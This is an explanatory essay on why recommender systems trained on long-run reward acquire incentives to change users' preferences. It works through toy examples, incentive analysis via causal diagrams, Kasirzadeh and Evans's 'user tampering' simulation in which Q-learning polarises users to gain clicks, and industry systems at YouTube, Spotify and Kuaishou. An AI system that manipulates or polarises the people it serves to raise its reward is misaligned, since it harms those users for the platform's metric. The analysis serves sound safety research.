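When users react to recommendations, it is no longer obvious what the best item would have earned. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, show that the standard definition of regret keeps the actual history and changes only the current choice. This describes an impossible situation, in which the user reacts to one series of recommendations while the system makes another. They propose policy regret, which compares what the algorithm earned with what an alternative would have earned if used from the first round, including the effects of the user reactions it would have caused. *Policy Regret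 in Repeated Games* (2018) also states that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

Ordinary regret and policy regret differ when a platform always shows the explainer. Its users stay newcomers, and the explainer is the better choice for them at every impression, so ordinary regret is zero. Policy regret is 7.5 − 5.0 = 2.5 clicks, because showing the serial from the start would have turned a newcomer into a follower. Always showing the serial also has zero ordinary regret, since followers prefer it, so ordinary regret can't be used to tell a platform that changes all its users from one that changes none.

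If changed users click more, an algorithm with low policy regret must change them, or it will fall behind an alternative that does. It can do this without a model of the user. Arora and colleagues propose holding one option fixed for a batch of rounds and giving an ordinary bandit only the batch's average reward. For a user who starts as a newcomer, with batches of five impressions, the explainer scores 0.5 and the serial scores (0.3 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 0.70. The bandit then picks the serial, because the batch average includes the effect of changing the user.

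Arora and colleagues prove that batching works if responses depend only on a limited number of recent choices. The followers in the example never forget the serial, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them, even though batching finds the serial here. If responses can depend on the whole history of choices, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. The proof uses an environment where one wrong first move ruins every later round. A user would behave like this if they saw something repellent on their first visit and ignored the platform from then on.

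### Attracting a different audience

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2018), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, drop the fixed-reward assumption in a different way. Their users each visit once and keep their tastes, but past successes affect who comes next. A site whose liberal articles do well, for instance, attracts more liberal readers. The chance that the next visitor prefers item a is proportional to

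(Sₐ + θₐ)^α

where Sₐ is the number of rewards item a has earned, θₐ is its initial popularity, and α sets how strongly success attracts like-minded visitors. Visitors who do not prefer the item they see never produce a reward.

Early luck can then decide what the platform learns. Suppose two items both start with a popularity of 1, and α is 1. Visitors who prefer the first item click it with probability 0.5, and visitors who prefer the second item click it with probability 0.3. If the second item gets nine clicks before the first gets any, only one visitor in eleven will prefer the first item. The first item's click rate among all visitors is then about 5%, against 27% for the second, even though visitors who prefer the first item are more likely to click their preferred item.

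Shah and colleagues prove that UCB has some chance of never earning a reward from the better item, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Exploring at random for a while and then committing to the apparent winner also falls short of the best achievable result. Their algorithm shows whichever item has earned the least until all have earned enough, then commits to the one that needed the fewest showings. This keeps the audience balanced while the platform is learning.

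The benchmark in this work is an oracle that always shows the item with the highest click rate among its fans. Over time, the audience comes to consist entirely of people who prefer that item. A low-regret algorithm must cause much the same shift. Shah and colleagues treat this as an opportunity, and describe "purposefully shifting the arrivals to a profit-maximizing population". Krueger and colleagues cite the paper as an attempt to exploit the kind of shift they want learners not to pursue.

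There is some evidence that audiences respond to recommendation quality. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports a high correlation, in data from a commercial music recommender, between how well recommendations match users' preferences and whether users leave. This correlation motivates its model, in which tastes stay fixed and arrival rates change. The correlation supports the general idea of a shifting audience, but not the formula above.

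### Bandits for people whose tastes move

In *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (2022), Agarwal and Brown model a single user whose choices change their later preferences. In each round, the recommender shows a menu of k items out of n, and the user picks one. A memory vector records the share of past choices that went to each item. For instance, the vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after six thrillers, three comedies and one documentary. An unknown function turns this vector into a score for every item, and the user picks each item on the menu with probability proportional to its score. If the menu has only two items, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the user picks the first 75% of the time.

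The recommender must earn as much reward as possible while keeping the user's choices varied. Agarwal and Brown measure variety with entropy, which is zero if the user always picks the same item and highest if the user picks all items equally often. They require the final record of choices to have a minimum entropy.

Two natural benchmarks for the algorithm are unfair because even a recommender that knows the preference function exactly can't match them. One is the best fixed way of choosing menus, which may pay off only late, and only if the system commits early to a course it can't reverse. The other is the best mix of choices available from a user with a perfectly even history. Pursuing that mix can move the user to a state where it is no longer achievable.

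The benchmark therefore includes only mixes of choices that the system could produce through its selection of menus, whatever the user's history. Compared with the best sufficiently varied mix in this set, the algorithm's regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4). This result requires that the user always has some minimum chance of picking any item, and that the whole preference function can be learned from how the user behaves when past choices are spread almost evenly across items.

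The algorithm steers the user before it starts to optimise. It first shows the items the user has chosen least, to even out the memory vector. It then moves the vector to several nearby points and tests the user's choices at each one, because it can only learn how preferences respond to history by changing that history. Agarwal and Brown see their results as a case for diverse recommendations, since these avoid "rabbit holes" from which the platform may struggle to bring the user back.

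Their follow-up, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2023), assumes that older choices influence a user's preferences less than recent ones. If preferences also rise with familiarity regularly enough, an algorithm can do nearly as well as almost any mix of choices, including one concentrated on the most profitable items. The fading influence of old choices makes mistakes reversible, but it also gives the recommender more power over the preferences the user ends up with. These algorithms are bandits because they observe only the reward of the item the user picks, but they also account for how the current menu changes later choices, so Agarwal and Brown describe the task as reinforcement learning over the user's preferences.

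## Why would a system rewarded over the long run learn to change its users?

When an RL system shows a newcomer the serial, it credits that choice with part of the clicks that come later, which a bandit does not do. If later clicks are weighted heavily enough, the best policy is to turn newcomers into followers, and a learner that searches for the best policy may find it.

### Recommendation as a decision process

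The standard formulation in RL is called a Markov decision process. It has states s (the system's record of the user), actions a, rewards r, a discount factor γ and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the system shows item a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that still matters.

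The two-item example has two user states, newcomer and follower. Showing the serial turns a newcomer into a follower with probability 1. Showing the explainer leaves the user's state unchanged, and a follower never becomes a newcomer again.

The value V of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted total of all rewards from that state onwards. Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard equation for the value of taking one action and then following the policy:

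Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V_π(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. An action can therefore score well by earning a reward now or by moving the user into a state from which the policy will earn more. Xu and colleagues, who work on advertising at Meta, describe a good policy as one that also gains by "transitioning users to states with a higher propensity to convert". Converting means buying, subscribing or doing whatever else the advertiser wants.

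Some researchers regard this influence as a main reason to use RL. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, lists two promises of RL for recommenders: identifying hidden features of users, such as their interests and satisfaction, and influencing those features, for example to "create new interests".

### The threshold for showing the serial

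Suppose users keep coming back indefinitely. A follower who always sees the serial is worth

0.8 + 0.8γ + 0.8γ² + … = 0.8 / (1 − γ)

A newcomer who always sees the explainer is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ). A newcomer who sees the serial yields 0.3 clicks now and is a follower from the next impression on, for a total of 0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ). Showing the serial first is better when

0.3 + 0.8γ / (1 − γ) > 0.5 / (1 − γ)

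Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) gives 0.3(1 − γ) + 0.8γ > 0.5, which simplifies to 0.5γ > 0.2, or γ > 0.4.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the serial is worth 7.5 clicks and the explainer 5.0. At 0.3, the serial is worth 0.64 and the explainer 0.71, so the best policy doesn't change newcomers. The threshold above which the serial is worth more is almost the same for ten impressions as for an unlimited number. With only two impressions it rises to two-thirds, because the second alone has to make up for the 0.2 clicks lost on the first.

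### How the later reward reaches the earlier choice

Q-learning, a common RL algorithm, does not need these probabilities in advance. It keeps an estimate of Q for each combination of state and item. After every impression, it moves the estimate for the item it showed towards

r + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

With γ at 0.9, the estimate for showing followers the serial climbs towards 8.0. Whenever a newcomer sees the serial, the next state is "follower", so the algorithm moves the estimate for showing newcomers the serial towards an average of 0.3 + 0.9 × 8.0 = 7.5. The estimate for showing them the explainer settles lower, so the policy switches to the serial. Without any concept of taste or persuasion, the algorithm learns that some records are worth more than others and that showing the serial produces the more valuable ones.

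This works because the state includes the viewing history, which distinguishes newcomers from followers. Without it, all users would be in the same state, the second term of the equation would be the same for both items, and the comparison would depend only on immediate clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise point out that, in real designs, an RL algorithm can't connect its recommendations to their later effects without a record of behaviour in the state.

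The viewing history stopped the supervised click predictor from converting newcomers, because it showed that they rarely click the serial, but the same history lets the RL system learn that converting them increases its long-run reward.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for finding such incentives without knowing any of the probabilities. The method uses a causal influence diagram, with a square for the system's decision, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow into the square means that the system has that information when it decides, and any other arrow means that one variable directly affects another.

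A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X matters to its reward. Formally, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here U is the total reward and o is what the system observes before deciding. U(X_d) is the total reward if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else still followed from the actual decision. For example, suppose the actual decision is a plan of ten serials, d is a plan of ten explainers, and X is whether the user becomes a follower. Ten explainers would leave the user a newcomer. If ten serials did too, they would get 3.0 expected clicks instead of 7.5, so the influence on the user accounts for 4.5 of the 7.5 expected clicks.

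Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. In their example, posts affect a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks. They suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might gain by choosing posts that stir strong emotions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system has no control incentive on them because no arrow leads to them from the decision. It also has no control incentive on a variable that it affects but that does not affect reward.

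To use this method, someone has to know which arrows to draw, and a chain of arrows does not show how strong the incentive is. The diagram looks the same whether a recommendation triples later clicks or raises them by a millionth.

### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply the method to the decision process that most RL recommenders use. Their diagram includes the hidden variable for interests that recorded behaviour doesn't capture. One chain of arrows runs from a recommendation to the recorded click and then to the reward, and designers intend the system to use this chain. A second chain runs from the recommendation to the user's hidden preferences at the next step, then to later recorded behaviour, then to later reward. This second chain creates a control incentive on the user's preferences.

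They define user tampering as "learnable" if the system can influence the hidden preferences and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation than the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable even if no actual system has learned it.

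By these definitions, an RL system with a discount factor of 0.9 exploits user tampering in the two-item example. It shows newcomers the serial, but the same training would have led it to show them the explainer if the serial had no effect on people.

Meeting the second definition does not show that a policy uses the influence as a means to reward. The history-blind click predictor also shows the serial only because its training log came from users whom the serial had changed. Without that effect, it would have estimated 0.3 for the serial instead of 0.70 and shown the explainer. Kasirzadeh and Evans restrict the definition to RL systems, so it does not formally apply to a click predictor. But the comparison it describes detects any influence that changed what a system learned, whether or not training rewarded it.

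They class user tampering as tampering with transitions, unlike tampering with the reward function, a better-known problem in AI safety. In reward function tampering, a system changes the rule that scores outcomes so that the same outcome earns more. A recommender that changes its users doesn't change this rule, so a click is worth 1 before and after. It changes how likely the user is to click, which is a fact about the environment.

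The distinction matters in practice because several proposed solutions to reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect the states the system will observe. A user's preferences do affect those states, because the state records behaviour that the preferences helped to produce. One solution that carries over in principle is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model would go out of date if the user took up an interest independently.

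### A simulated recommender that polarises

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender to check whether a standard algorithm would find a tampering strategy. The recommender shows each user 30 political posts in turn, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. Its input is six numbers, which are the counts of posts shown and posts clicked so far for each type of source. The discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first.

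There are five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies the user's chance of clicking left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, while centrist users never change. The effect simplifies a finding from social media research that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan.

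The recommender used plain Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy in a problem of this size. The deep-learning versions common in industry lack that guarantee and might have missed a tampering strategy. After training, the researchers ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user.

With left-wing users, the policy mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts for the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although the user was unlikely to click them. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it could not change, it followed their initial preferences. The policy also went through the three phases with four user types it had not been trained on.

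A rough calculation for the strong left user shows why the detour can produce more clicks. Without polarisation, 22 left-wing posts get 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 expected clicks. Seven right-wing posts followed by fifteen left-wing posts get 0.7 clicks plus fifteen times the new probability of clicking a left-wing post. The total is 11.95 if that probability reaches its maximum of 0.75, and it exceeds 8.8 if the probability is above 0.54. To raise the probability from 0.4 to above 0.54, each right-wing post must increase it by a little over 4% on average.

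Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a crude bandit-like baseline, which picks sources at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned similar total rewards. They find this troubling, because repeated training runs kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one did about as well. But the baseline also causes some polarisation, because about three of its ten random posts oppose a partisan user's views. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a platform would lose by never polarising anyone.

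The simulation shows that ordinary Q-learning can discover and use an effect on preferences even when nobody has programmed the algorithm to look for it. It is not evidence that real users respond this way, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would respond. When Carroll and colleagues compared RL with myopic policies in simulation, they also had to assume how users respond.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage them to change users' political beliefs, making influence the goal rather than a means to clicks. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that current techniques could achieve it.

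### Supervised models that predict long-run value

A platform can acquire part of the same incentive without an RL algorithm. Suppose it trains a supervised model to predict how many clicks a user will make over this impression and the next nine, given the item shown now, and then ranks items by that prediction. The model is trained only to be accurate, like a click predictor. But the ranking now favours items that are followed by more clicks, including items that increase later clicks by changing the user.

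The model's predictions depend on the policy that produced its training data. The table shows accurate predictions for a newcomer under three such policies, assuming the logs contain some examples of every choice.

| Policy that produced the data | Serial now | Explainer now |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss at every impression | 6.15 | 5.85 |
| Always the explainer | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Explainer for newcomers, serial for followers | 7.5 | 5.0 |

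In the first and third cases, the platform would show newcomers the serial. In the second case it would not, because the current policy would never show a new follower another episode, so the conversion would be wasted.

RL theorists call this procedure a step of policy improvement. The system estimates the long-run value of each action under its current policy, then chooses the best action in every state. If the estimates are exact, the new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state. Xu and colleagues prove that this also holds when a platform ranks by a weighted average of its existing score and the long-run value. Repeating the step eventually leads to the optimal policy in a problem with finitely many states and actions.

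Retraining can take a platform from the second row of the table to full conversion in two rounds. Under the always-explainer policy, a follower is worth 5.3 clicks if shown the serial now and 5.0 otherwise, so the first update shows followers the serial. This is the policy in the third row. The next model predicts 7.5 clicks for a newcomer who sees the serial, so the platform starts converting everyone. Retraining a plain click predictor does not tend to move the platform toward conversion.

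Spotify built a system of this kind for podcasts, which Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) describe in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*. The existing system ranked shows by the probability that the user would listen. The new one multiplies this probability by 1 plus the show's predicted "stickiness", the number of later days within a 60-day window on which the user would return to the show after a first listen. The researchers estimate stickiness by regularised least-squares regression on past discoveries, which pulls the estimates for shows with little data towards a prior expectation. They identify the new ranking as one policy-improvement step.

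In an A/B test of a single banner recommendation, the old system, the new one and two variants of the new one all picked the same show for about 37% of users. Among the other users, the new system led to fewer first listens than the old one but 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show over 60 days. Maystre and colleagues say they aim to help users form lasting listening habits. The test shows that the long-run target changes what the system recommends and how people then behave, but it doesn't show whether the system created new tastes or got better at finding shows that people would have liked all along.

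Pinterest uses a less direct method. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports that return visits are a poor training target because they are sparse, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. Pinterest instead trains models to predict behaviour that tends to precede return visits, such as saves and downloads later in the same session, and adds these predictions to the ranking score. The paper describes this as a practical surrogate for the long-run rewards used in RL.

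Such a surrogate preserves the incentive only to the extent that it tracks the effects of recommendations. Wang and colleagues chose their signals using observational data, in which longer sessions preceded faster returns. But an enthusiastic user may both stay longer and return sooner, regardless of what Pinterest shows. The company's A/B tests give some support for a causal effect, since one version of the reward raised weekly active users by about 0.1%.

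One of Pinterest's rewards directly encourages people to broaden their interests by doubling the training weight of examples in which a user engaged with an item unlike their established interests. In a test, the share of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways rose by 0.18%. The long-run incentive can thus favour wider interests as well as the narrower or more extreme ones that Russell fears.

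### Obstacles to learning the strategy

An incentive has no effect on a learner that can't detect it. A single recommendation probably changes a person's tastes very little, while two items can differ greatly in how many immediate clicks they get. Mladenov and colleagues note that some changes in users take months, and that a policy's influence can extend over 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

One model of a recommender has two kinds of content. "Chocolate" gets more engagement now but slowly lowers the user's satisfaction, while "kale" gets less engagement now but slowly raises it. Lower satisfaction reduces engagement with everything. The best long-run policy therefore recommends kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate once it is high enough, so planning ahead protects users up to a point. But the two actions are so close in value that ten runs of Q-learning could barely distinguish them at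 most levels of satisfaction when the system's information about satisfaction had some noise.

Spotify's data illustrate the scale of this problem. Maystre and colleagues tried to tell the old and new podcast policies apart by total podcast listening over the 60 days after a single recommendation, but a sample of 2.56 million was not enough. Their method, which counts only listening to the recommended show and uses data from earlier discoveries, would need about 120,000 times less data for the same precision.

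That saving depends on assuming that a recommendation affects later listening only to the recommended show. The serial in the two-item example would still get credit, since recommending it raises later clicks on it. The strategy in the political simulation would not, because the system shows right-wing posts to raise clicks on left-wing ones. A method that makes the signal strong enough to learn from can therefore also keep the system from learning some forms of tampering.

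Mladenov and colleagues instead propose repeating the same action for a fixed number of steps, much as Arora and colleagues do with their batches. If the better action is the right choice at every step, repeating it loses no reward, while the losses from repeating the worse action add up and become easier to see. This works whichever item benefits, so it could also help a learner detect effects that one kind of content has on another.

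Even a clear change in a user can be hard to trace to its cause. *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a synthetic task in which the user's situation at each step averages the effects of several recent recommendations. Many RL methods would fail to isolate the recommendation responsible for a change. In the two-item example the cause is obvious, because a single showing of the serial produces the whole change.

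Slow change also requires a longer horizon. Suppose a newcomer has to see the serial m times, clicking with probability 0.3 each time, before becoming a follower. The same algebra as before gives the condition

γᵐ > 0.4

If conversion takes ten showings, the discount factor must exceed 0.91, and if it takes a hundred, the factor must exceed 0.99. Maystre and colleagues mention two earlier RL recommenders, for news and for products, with discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation. At 0.4, the serial and the explainer would have equal value even if one showing were enough. At 0.9, conversion would be worthwhile only if it took no more than eight showings.

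Other systems have similar limits. *RecoMind* (2025) optimises engagement within a single session, so changing a user helps only if it raises engagement before the session ends. Xu and colleagues look back 15 days, which they equate to a discount factor of about 0.8 per day. With one showing a day, a conversion would be worthwhile under that factor if it took four days, but not if it took five. These limits come partly from storage and engineering constraints, and Xu and colleagues were already testing a pipeline that could extend the window to 60 days.

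Finally, the learner needs examples of what each recommendation does. If a platform has only ever shown newcomers the explainer, its logs contain no evidence of how the serial affects them. The theory behind Spotify's system assumes that the existing policy has some chance of making every possible recommendation. Xu and colleagues say that logged data rarely cover enough possibilities for a learner to find the best policy offline. They also had business reasons to stay close to the existing system, so they kept the long-run estimate below 8% of the ranking score. Even so, conversions rose by 4–10% in a six-week test.

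A simulation can run as many episodes as the algorithm needs. A platform cannot return a user to an earlier state and try again, but it can pool data across users. Q-learning updates its estimates one step at a time, so it can in principle assemble a long strategy from short pieces of many people's histories, even if nobody has experienced the whole sequence. The estimated value of such a strategy becomes less reliable the further the strategy departs from the logs.

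## Which of these methods do large platforms run?

Large platforms mostly run combinations of these methods. The most common design ranks items by a weighted sum of supervised predictions. Where companies use RL, it usually controls one part of such a system. In several recent cases, its reward covers only the response to the current item, so training gives it no more incentive to change the user than a bandit has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) finds that field applications of RL outside games, robotics and language models are rare, and that few are adequately documented.

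### YouTube's early systems

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an RL system that chose candidate videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside each video. It was one of many systems that did this, and a separate model ranked the candidates. The state was a list of numbers summarising the user's history, which a neural network updated as the user watched more videos. A video that the user ignored earned zero reward, and other rewards reflected activity such as clicks and watch time. Training credited each recommendation with rewards over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Chen and colleagues discounted later rewards but did not publish the discount factor.

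The algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. On logged data, this favours whatever earlier recommenders showed most, because those items supply most of the examples. The researchers therefore weighted the examples. The update for showing video a to a user in state s is proportional to

[π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the new policy shows the video, β is the probability that the earlier recommenders did, and R is the total reward that followed. The last term is the direction to move the parameters to make the video more likely. If the earlier recommenders showed a video 1% of the time and the new policy would show it 3% of the time, the example gets three times the weight. Engineers call this reweighting an off-policy correction because the data come from other policies.

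A toy simulation in the paper has ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, and an old recommender that shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without the correction, the learner shows the two middle items most and the best item only 4.5% of the time. With the correction, it learns to show the best item every time.

The correction applies only to the choice itself. It doesn't adjust the later rewards, which were collected under the old recommenders, although the new policy would have shown users other things after that choice. In the two-item example, the serial would get credit for creating a follower only if the old recommenders then showed that follower more episodes. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) reduces this problem by extending the correction to later steps.

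YouTube's system also learned nothing from the later effects of videos that users ignored, because Chen and colleagues assumed that such videos do not affect the user and left them out of both the state and the policy's updates. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's political simulation, opposing posts polarised users who seldom clicked them, and a system built this way would miss most of that effect.

In live tests, adding exploratory data from 5% of users raised watch time by 0.07%. The off-policy correction did not detectably change watch time, though people viewed 0.53% more videos. A refined version that accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once then raised watch time by 0.85%. Both groups in each test used the same reward function, so these gains came from better data and better corrections, and the tests do not show how much the long horizon contributed.

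Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested the effect of the time horizon more directly. YouTube's homepage ranker combined several predictions, including the user's immediate engagement with a video. The researchers replaced only that prediction with an estimate of long-run engagement. The control system used the same network design and inputs (the user's history, past responses and fixed attributes), so the groups differed mainly in how far ahead the target measured engagement.

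The SlateQ method deals with the huge number of possible sets of videos. Even a catalogue of 20 videos allows 1,140 different sets of three. To value a set, SlateQ multiplies each video's long-run value if picked by the probability that the user picks it, then adds up the results. Like the REINFORCE system, it assumes that videos the user passes over have no effect on what happens next.

Visits to the homepage can be minutes or days apart, so SlateQ discounts future rewards by elapsed time. If the user visits at times t₁ and t₂, the second reward counts γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) times as much as the first, where c sets the time scale. The researchers capped the horizon at a number of days, but didn't publish that number or the values of γ and c. In a three-week test, users who received the long-run version had sessions with significantly more engagement time. The paper shows the size of the gain only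 in a plot. The tested version made one step of policy improvement, as Spotify's podcast system did, and regular retraining would repeat the step.

### Predictions combined by weights

SlateQ changed one term of a scoring formula and left the rest in place. In the usual formula, a weighted sum of predictions like the one in X's 2026 code, the weights can favour items that change users even if no model looks past the current impression. Suppose a platform predicts shares as well as clicks, and a newcomer shares the explainer with probability 0.01 and the serial with probability 0.05. If a click has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of w, the serial ranks first when

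0.3 + 0.05w > 0.5 + 0.01w

which means w > 5. Any larger weight turns every newcomer into a follower, although both predictions are accurate. Weights this far apart do occur, as they reportedly did for replies and likes in X's 2023 code.

Engineers can set the weights by hand and adjust them after A/B tests. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, says this is difficult and does not tailor the weights to each user. Platforms also use search algorithms to set the weights. A common one, the cross-entropy method, tries a batch of random weight settings, keeps those that score best on a chosen measure, and draws the next batch near them. The measure can be something none of the underlying models predicts, such as return visits.

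### Rewards that reach across sessions

Kuaishou, whose app has about 400 million daily users, has published detailed accounts of RL that plans across visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses how to weight predictions such as watch time, likes and comments each time the app requests videos. Its state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past behaviour, the videos and responses from the last three requests, and features of the candidate videos. Its action is a set of eight weights, each between 0 and 4. The app then shows the six videos with the highest weighted sums of the predictions.

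The system learns to minimise the total time between sessions, over an unlimited number of sessions. The discount factor is 0.95 per session, with no discounting within a session, so a return 14 sessions later counts about half as much. If the reward were clicks and the serial appeared once per session, turning a newcomer into a follower would be worthwhile even if it took 17 showings, compared with eight at a discount factor of 0.9.

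Return times are delayed and noisy, as return visits were for Pinterest, so the researchers also reward watch time and interactions at each request and add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user histories. They train separate policies for heavy and light users so that heavy users' data do not dominate.

In a live test against the cross-entropy method, the system's gains grew slowly for 80 days and then sharply until about day 100. By then people were opening the app 0.45% more often and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The test compared two different algorithms, so it does not isolate the effect of looking further ahead. A simulator built from Kuaishou's logs gives a cleaner comparison. There, a simple version of the system that considered only the next return produced an average gap of 2.00 days between visits. Raising its discount factor to 0.9 reduced the gap to 1.96 days. The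 full system reached 1.89 days.

Kuaishou has also applied RL to long-term relationships between viewers and video creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose state includes the viewer, the creator, their past interactions and the time since the last one. Clicks, substantial views, follows and virtual gifts each earn a reward of 1, and the system estimates a separate long-run value for each kind of response. The system acts by adjusting the ranking score of that creator's item. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best in simulation.

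A viewer may not see the same creator again for weeks, and Kuaishou's stored histories are limited in length. As a result, the researchers could link only 47% of interactions to the previous one between the same viewer and creator. They therefore trained another model to predict the state at the next interaction, which let the RL system learn even from a first encounter.

In a test from July to October 2024, the system raised revenue on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, Kuaishou's sister app, by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 60.3%) and the number of new fans by 8.3%. The effects on Kuaishou's short-video feed were much smaller. Daily time in the app rose by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues say that even a 0.02% gain in retention represents millions of additional active users, but 0.02% of 400 million users is only 80,000.

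This system resembles the two-item example more than the others do, because turning a casual viewer into a regular one can increase its long-run reward. In simulation, its click rate was lower than an ordinary ranking model's (0.50 versus 0.59), but users watched more than six times as long per session. As with Spotify's podcasts, the live tests cannot distinguish new tastes from existing ones that were newly discovered.

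Kuaishou has also run a live test of a policy-optimisation method for combining scores in its search engine, described in *SaFRO* (2026). The paper uses a simulator of users' next-day returns to compare the method with earlier systems, including the one built by Cai and colleagues.

Other companies have published work on long-horizon systems with narrower tasks. Rawat describes a Facebook system that decides whether to send or drop each notification. Its reward counts interactions and activity but subtracts a penalty for sending. The system replaced a supervised one for some notifications. Spotify's podcast system estimates value over 60 days, and Meta's advertising system does so over 15 days.

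An RL system with a long horizon may plan for a product's future rather than a user's. On the shopping site Taobao, one such system plans over the early life of a new product. Its state is the product's history of exposure, interactions and sales, and its discount factor is 0.5 per day. Its objective rewards building an audience for the product, whether or not any particular shopper comes back. In a one-week test, page views of new products rose by 8.67%.

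### RL algorithms with an immediate reward

OneRec, which Kuaishou introduced in 2025, generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Each video has a three-token code, and the model predicts the code of a suitable video from the user's history. Engineers first train the model on logged recommendations and then tune it with reinforcement learning.

During tuning, the model generates 512 videos for each user in a 1% sample. A separate reward model, trained on responses such as clicks, likes and long views, scores each video. Training then makes the model more likely to generate the videos with above-average scores and less likely to generate the others. The calculation does not include the user's next state, so it needs no discount factor and does not reward the model for changing the user. The model therefore has the same incentives as a bandit, except that its rewards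 are predictions rather than observed responses.

The choice of immediate reward still affects what people see. In one test, the researchers rewarded only the predicted chance that the user would view the video. With 32 generated candidates, RL raised time in the app from 0.10% below the old system's level to 0.39% above it, but lowered the number of videos viewed from 4.2% below the old level to 9.9% below. Without a filter, OneRec also showed more clips from accounts that mass-produce viral content. The researchers reduced the reward for such clips above a set share of recommendations, which cut the clips' exposure by 9.59% while watch time stayed stable.

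*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the predicted score with observed behaviour. The reward covers one video at a time and compares how long a user played it with how long the same user played earlier videos of similar length. The top quarter of results earn +1, an explicit dislike earns −1, and training ignores the rest. If someone starts watching everything for longer, the threshold for +1 will soon rise, which weakens any benefit from increasing that person's viewing in general.

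Kuaishou also uses RL for tasks other than choosing videos. *RECAP* (2026) applies it offline to train a language model that writes profiles of users' interests. Another model uses these profiles to find candidate videos. On the company's overseas service, adding the profiles raised usage time by 0.139%. A company's paper that mentions reinforcement learning therefore does not by itself show that the system has an incentive to change users.

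The reported gains do not reveal the horizon either. The table shows live results from Kuaishou's main app.

| System | How far the reward reaches | Change in app use | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Later sessions | +0.450% (opens) | +0.063% (day 7) |
| Li and colleagues | Later interactions with the same creator | +0.083% (time) | +0.021% (weekly) |
| *OneRec Technical Report*, with the reward model choosing among generated videos | One video | +0.54% (time) | +0.05% (7-day measure) |
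| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, compared with the first OneRec | One video | +0.467% (time) | +0.069% (7-day measure) |

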